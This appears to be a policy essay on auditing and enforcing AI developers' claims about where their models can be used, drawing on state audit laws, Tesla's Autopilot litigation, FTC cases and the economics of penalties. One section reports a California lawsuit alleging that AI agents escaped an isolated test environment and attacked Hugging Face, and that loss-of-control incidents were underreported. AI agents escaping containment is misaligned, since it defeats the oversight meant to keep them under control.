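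Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which private auditors get deep access to confidential information and provide one of four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The scheme covers unreliable performance as well as misuse and security, which makes it more useful for scope claims than the new state laws.

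Those laws mostly concern whether a developer follows its own procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the annual auditor to check that a developer has published its model's intended uses, but not that the model performs well in them.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations. The law doesn't require any developer to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how to license auditors, as reported in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

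*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested modelling it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered to host outside evaluators. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for accepting the offer.

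### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let the audited company pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. California's companion law, AB 1405, prohibits auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, according to CalMatters. These rules stop crude bribery, but an auditor may still want to be hired again the next year.

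The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects reputation to restrain auditors, and cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's books. But Andersen approved those books even though it had a reputation to protect.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A stronger remedy would be for the state to collect the audit fees and assign the auditor. Illinois could build on its agency's existing power to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

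Using government auditors would remove the commercial pressure but might introduce political pressure. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, nominally an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some private evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement.

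Developers could also employ auditors who report directly to the board, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends. These auditors could keep better incident records than an outsider who visits once a year, but they would still work for the company.

### Secrets and a shortage of assessors

Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because the findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern is legitimate. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access to a model can help someone extract its training data or copy its abilities.

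Illinois gives the auditor access to unredacted material, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The developer can also redact the report before publication, and the state receives the redacted version. At the federal level, MLex (2026) reports criticism of the Trump administration for withholding details of a voluntary assessment scheme that it promised in June.

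Scope claims involve less information that needs to be kept confidential. A developer can publish how often its model fails on notes about pregnant patients without disclosing how it trained the model. The test cases should stay confidential, but the failure rate, sample size and test conditions should be published. If a developer wants to redact any of these, the auditor should say so in the summary.

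The shortage of qualified people will be harder to fix. After the Illinois legislature passed its act, MultiState estimated that auditors had about a year and a half to build the required expertise. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), California doesn't have to set up its registry of auditors until January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. The software industry group BSA opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that auditors would be competent. It would prefer California to use national and international accreditation, so that auditors wouldn't have to qualify separately in each state.

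Accreditation alone wouldn't train auditors, and audits of scope claims need more kinds of expertise than audits of company procedures. Illinois requires its auditors to have access to specialists in the safety of frontier models. To audit the second-opinion tool, those specialists would also need doctors to grade the answers and a statistician to design the sample.

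## How a scope claim could be enforced

If an auditor finds that a scope claim is false, somebody still has to make the developer correct it or pay for the harm. The new AI laws don't penalize developers for most false scope claims, so enforcement depends mainly on older law. Regulators, injured people and shareholders have already used much of that law against Tesla.

### Tesla's product names

In May 2021 Tesla began advertising "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website, describing trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Both systems needed constant supervision, and the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers. Tesla replied that its disclosures corrected any false impression the names gave, but a judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California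 DMV* (2024).

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla. The judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to travel safely without a driver's constant attention (quoted in Daily Dot). The judge also said the name "Autopilot" was part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

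The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It did not suspend the manufacturing licence, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

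A week later Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Konnath (2026), in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla has changed its marketing but still disputes the finding that led to the change.

An AI developer that advertised a model for medicine while its terms excluded diagnosis could face the same accusation, and it could not rely on those terms as a defense. But nearly five years passed between the first advertisement and the correction, and the case ended without a fine.

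Buyers have sued too, but unlike the DMV, they face a dispute over who saw the company's claims. In August 2026 Tesla asked a federal appeals court to break up classes of customers who say its self-driving promises deceived them. It argued that nobody had shown that every member saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. That argument would be even stronger for a false statement in a system card, because few customers open one.

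### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a stricter requirement than SB 53 imposes.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado comes closest to a dispute over an operating domain. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing and was right 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled without paying a fine, but it had to tell customers about the settlement and cannot repeat such claims without reliable evidence.

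DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", paid $193,000 in a similar settlement. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer.

The FTC has since become less willing to hold a developer responsible for what customers might do with its tool. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing assistant, because customers could use the tool to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 it set that order aside, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. The agency still pursues false claims about what a tool can do.

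The FTC's powers are also modest. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although breaking a later order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. It also needs an objective claim to test. "Reads chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist" would qualify, but "Our most capable model" probably wouldn't, and a usage policy that merely permits medical use isn't a claim about performance.

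### The wrong road, in front of a jury

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on Card Sound Road, an almost unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped a phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

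As in the crash near Williston, Tesla's manual ruled out Autosteer on this kind of road. The software recognised the road well enough to limit cruise control to 45 mph, which McGee overrode with the accelerator, but it still let him switch on Autopilot. He had also triggered 23 lockouts for inattention in three months, and could clear each one by shifting into park and back into drive. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what the jury could hear.

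Tesla argued, as it had before the NTSB, that the driver of a Level 2 car chooses where to use the system, and it cited industry guidance. Tesla said that in 2019 only General Motors could restrict such a system by road, and that GM's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also argued that a maker has no duty to build a foolproof car.

Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, argued that letting drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain was itself a design defect. Bloom let the jury consider this. Tesla's expert had admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to that domain but chose not to, and the NTSB had recommended such a restriction in 2017. Under Florida law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Using Autopilot on the wrong kind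 of road therefore doesn't defeat the claim if the maker could reasonably have foreseen it.

Causation was a weak point for the plaintiffs. Their experts conceded that a road lock would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator, and that he might have reached for a phone in any car. Bloom left causation to the jury as well. She also allowed the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because they might struggle to find the risks in a manual on a touchscreen (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation.

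In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the case, lists awards of $42.57 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that the jury accepted both main theories, that Tesla didn't restrict which roads its system could be used on and that it monitored drivers poorly. The total doesn't show how much each theory contributed.

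Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to void the award or cut the punitive part to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Limiting punitive damages to three times Tesla's $42.57 million share of the compensation would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. Tesla's share is a third of the victims' $129 million loss, and a limit of three times the full loss would leave the punitive award unchanged.

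The Benavides verdict applies one state's law and is still on appeal, so it doesn't set a general rule. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla (Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Tesla settled the Mountain View case just before trial and settled another death case in September 2026 (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)). Settlements compensate families but don't show other makers what a court would have decided. In Benavides, Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, about a quarter of what the jury awarded (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

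### What a written limit does in court

Tesla's manual helped both sides. Tesla could use it to show that McGee had ignored an instruction, and most of the blame did fall on him. The plaintiffs could show from the same manual that Tesla knew where Autopilot was unsuitable and sold a car that let drivers use it there anyway. The record of lockouts also helped both sides, since it showed that McGee was careless and that Tesla had the data to notice.

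OpenAI has relied on its own written limits in the Raine case. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. In its November answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed, among other things, misuse and "unauthorized" or "unforeseeable" use. It pointed out that its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards or using ChatGPT for self-harm. It added that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

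The parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI will have difficulty calling the use unforeseeable, because it had prohibited that use and built software to detect it. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way its makers had programmed it to act. The complaint and the answer are the parties' claims, not court findings.

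Under California's standard jury instruction, this defence succeeds only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and if it counts as the only cause of the harm. A jury can still reduce damages for a user's own fault, so a breach of the terms may lower what a developer pays without removing its liability. The argument is weaker against someone who never accepted the terms, such as Benavides, who was beside the road, or a patient whose doctor uses a chatbot.

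A developer's edits to its rules could also become evidence. A plaintiff harmed in 2026 could ask why OpenAI's October 2025 rewording replaced "review" by a professional with "involvement". A developer can worry less about tightening its rules after an accident, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier fault.

New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must take reasonably foreseeable use into account, and a maker can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

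### Voluntary standards and the duty of care

In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, partly by looking at what other companies do. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* of 1932. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

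Bloom applied a similar principle to the product liability claim against Tesla. Compliance with industry standards is evidence that a product isn't defective, but it isn't conclusive. Evidence about competitors can also hurt a company's case, as GM's mapped highways hurt Tesla's.

In a 2024 RAND report on American tort law for AI developers, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues warned that developers that neglect industry-leading safety practices may greatly increase their liability. If most developers tested their models on each advertised use, a developer that didn't would have trouble explaining why. So a voluntary standard for stating operating domains could influence court decisions before any legislature made it compulsory.

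A plaintiff can use a company's own promises as evidence against it. In most American courts, breaking an internal rule doesn't prove negligence, though a jury may hear about it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish fewer specific commitments. A plaintiff can check a statement such as "we test every medical use on 5,000 cases" much more easily than "we take safety seriously".

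### Contracts and shareholders

A deployer that relies on a false scope claim might sue the developer for breach of contract, but the developer usually writes the contract and can limit its own liability. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, for example, generally capped its liability at the greater of $100 or a year's payments. A hospital group with bargaining power could insist on a warranty that the model performs to a stated level in a stated use, but a two-doctor clinic generally has to accept the standard terms. Those terms may also require the customer to cover the developer's losses if the customer breaks the usage policy, so a narrow scope clause can move the cost of an accident from the developer to the clinic.

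The deployer can't easily pass that cost on to the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline pointed to correct information elsewhere on the site and to terms that it didn't file in evidence. The tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The award was about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

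Securities law gives listed developers another reason to be careful, because investors can sue over false statements that moved the share price. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, had misled investors about its AI for taking drive-through orders, but it did not fine the company. Presto had said the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

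Private shareholders have a harder task because they generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's self-driving claims, with permission to amend it, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans. A successful suit could still cost a developer far more than a regulator's fine. A false claim that inflated a trillion-dollar company's shares by 1% would add $10 billion to its market value. The compensation would go to shareholders, though, not to patients who relied on the same claim.

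### Orders to change or withdraw a product

NHTSA's recall of Autopilot showed that a regulator can get new software into two million cars. AI developers that host their own models could update them faster, and regulators have already forced a few such changes.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected thieves. The FTC also told the company to delete the algorithms it had developed from customers' images. Although a supplier's contract had disclaimed any promise of accuracy, the FTC held Rite Aid responsible for deploying the system without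 testing it.

The EU's AI Office can now also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order cannot recover copies that people have already downloaded, and withdrawing a hosted model would also take it away from deployers who had done nothing wrong. Regulators will probably reserve full withdrawal for serious dangers and ask for narrower changes first.

### California's case against OpenAI

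On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident, which the court would have to resolve.

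Bonta says that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive and that its practices are a public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

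The suit concerns OpenAI's account of how it contained its own models, not a limit on customers, but a ruling for the state would suggest that general consumer law covers statements a developer makes in its safety documents. In a useful precedent for the nuisance claim, a California appeals court in 2017 upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous there.

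At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT itself, and some of their claims are closer to ordinary scope claims. According to Boone, the states allege, among other things, that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida sued first, in June 2026, on grounds that included deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks. Five weeks later, Uthmeier signed the brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla.

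### What a penalty is worth to a developer

A penalty deters a false claim only if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay, F the size of the penalty and G the gain from the claim. If a broad claim brings in $100 million and the chance of a penalty is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $500 million. Delay weakens it further. At a discount rate of 10%, a penalty five years away costs about 62% of its face value today.

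In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion. The table shows how long a company with annual revenue of exactly $20 billion would take to bring in various sums.

| Penalty or award | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's consumer law, per violation | $2,500 | 4 seconds |
| Florida's suit, maximum per violation | $10,000 | 16 seconds |
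| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Benavides verdict | $242.57 million | 4.4 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, maximum | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

The total from per-violation penalties depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that California has sued, the total would be $400,000. In a California case about misleading material for pelvic mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million at $1,250 per violation, because the courts counted individual brochures and instruction leaflets. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would remove part of G directly.

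The DMV's experience suggests that a threat to sales can work better than a fine. Tesla had defended the name "Autopilot" for years but dropped it within 60 days once its dealer licence was at risk. Electrek calls the timing convenient, since Tesla was already shifting its business towards Full Self-Driving, so the threat may not have been the only reason for the change.

Developers also choose their terms and their marketing separately. Suppose broad marketing adds $100 million in sales, and narrow terms halve the resulting liability. The figures here are invented.

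| Terms | Marketing | Extra sales | Expected liability | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million |
| Broad | Broad | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Narrow | Broad | $100 million | $30 million | $70 million |

The most profitable choice is to exclude a use in the terms and advertise it anyway. A court can ignore any exclusion that the marketing contradicts. That would raise the liability in the last row to $60 million, and the developer would gain nothing from the exclusion. Broad marketing would still pay unless its expected liability exceeded $110 million. At a 20% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to be above $550 million, more than twice the Benavides verdict.

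Some broad claims are true, and a developer may write narrow terms out of honest caution. Punitive damages help to separate honest developers from dishonest ones, because they depend on how badly the company behaved. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the Benavides verdict from the defence side, warns companies that they risk punitive awards when their marketing seems to overpromise.

### Making developers block what they exclude

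The most direct remedy would require a developer to block any use it excludes. The NTSB asked car makers to do this in 2017, and the EU's ban on AI-made sexual images already works similarly. If OpenAI's terms excluded a use but its product still complied with requests for it, the exclusion would give OpenAI no defence.

For language models, blocking would also stop people the developer didn't mean to exclude. Suppose a developer bans the screening of job applicants, and each day it receives 2,000 requests from employers ranking CVs and 20,000 from people improving their own. A filter that stops 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would block 1,800 requests from employers and 2,000 from job seekers. The developer could block fewer job seekers by checking who its customers are, but then every customer would have to hand over more personal information.

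The rule could also backfire, because a developer could avoid the duty to block by not excluding any uses. A regulator would have to pair the rule with a presumption about broadly marketed systems, like the one in the EU's draft guidelines. The developer would then have to either block a use or accept responsibility for it.

The cost of testing would burden small deployers most. If a developer required $30,000 worth of tests before it unlocked a high-stakes use, a company with $300 million in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $300,000 would spend 10%. Some useful products would never appear, and large companies would face less competition. Sharing test results, as in the aircraft-engine approach, would lower the cost.

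Legislators have instead proposed changing who is liable for harm. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if they held a certificate from an independent body. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish model cards and explain the products' known failures and appropriate domains of use to those professionals. The bill would reward developers for publishing the kind of document they rarely publish now, but it would leave doctors liable for mistakes they may not be able to detect.

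The AI LEAD Act, a rival Senate bill from the same year, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products and would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract. A clinic could then recover more from a developer whose scope claim was false, though the clinic would probably pay more for the model.
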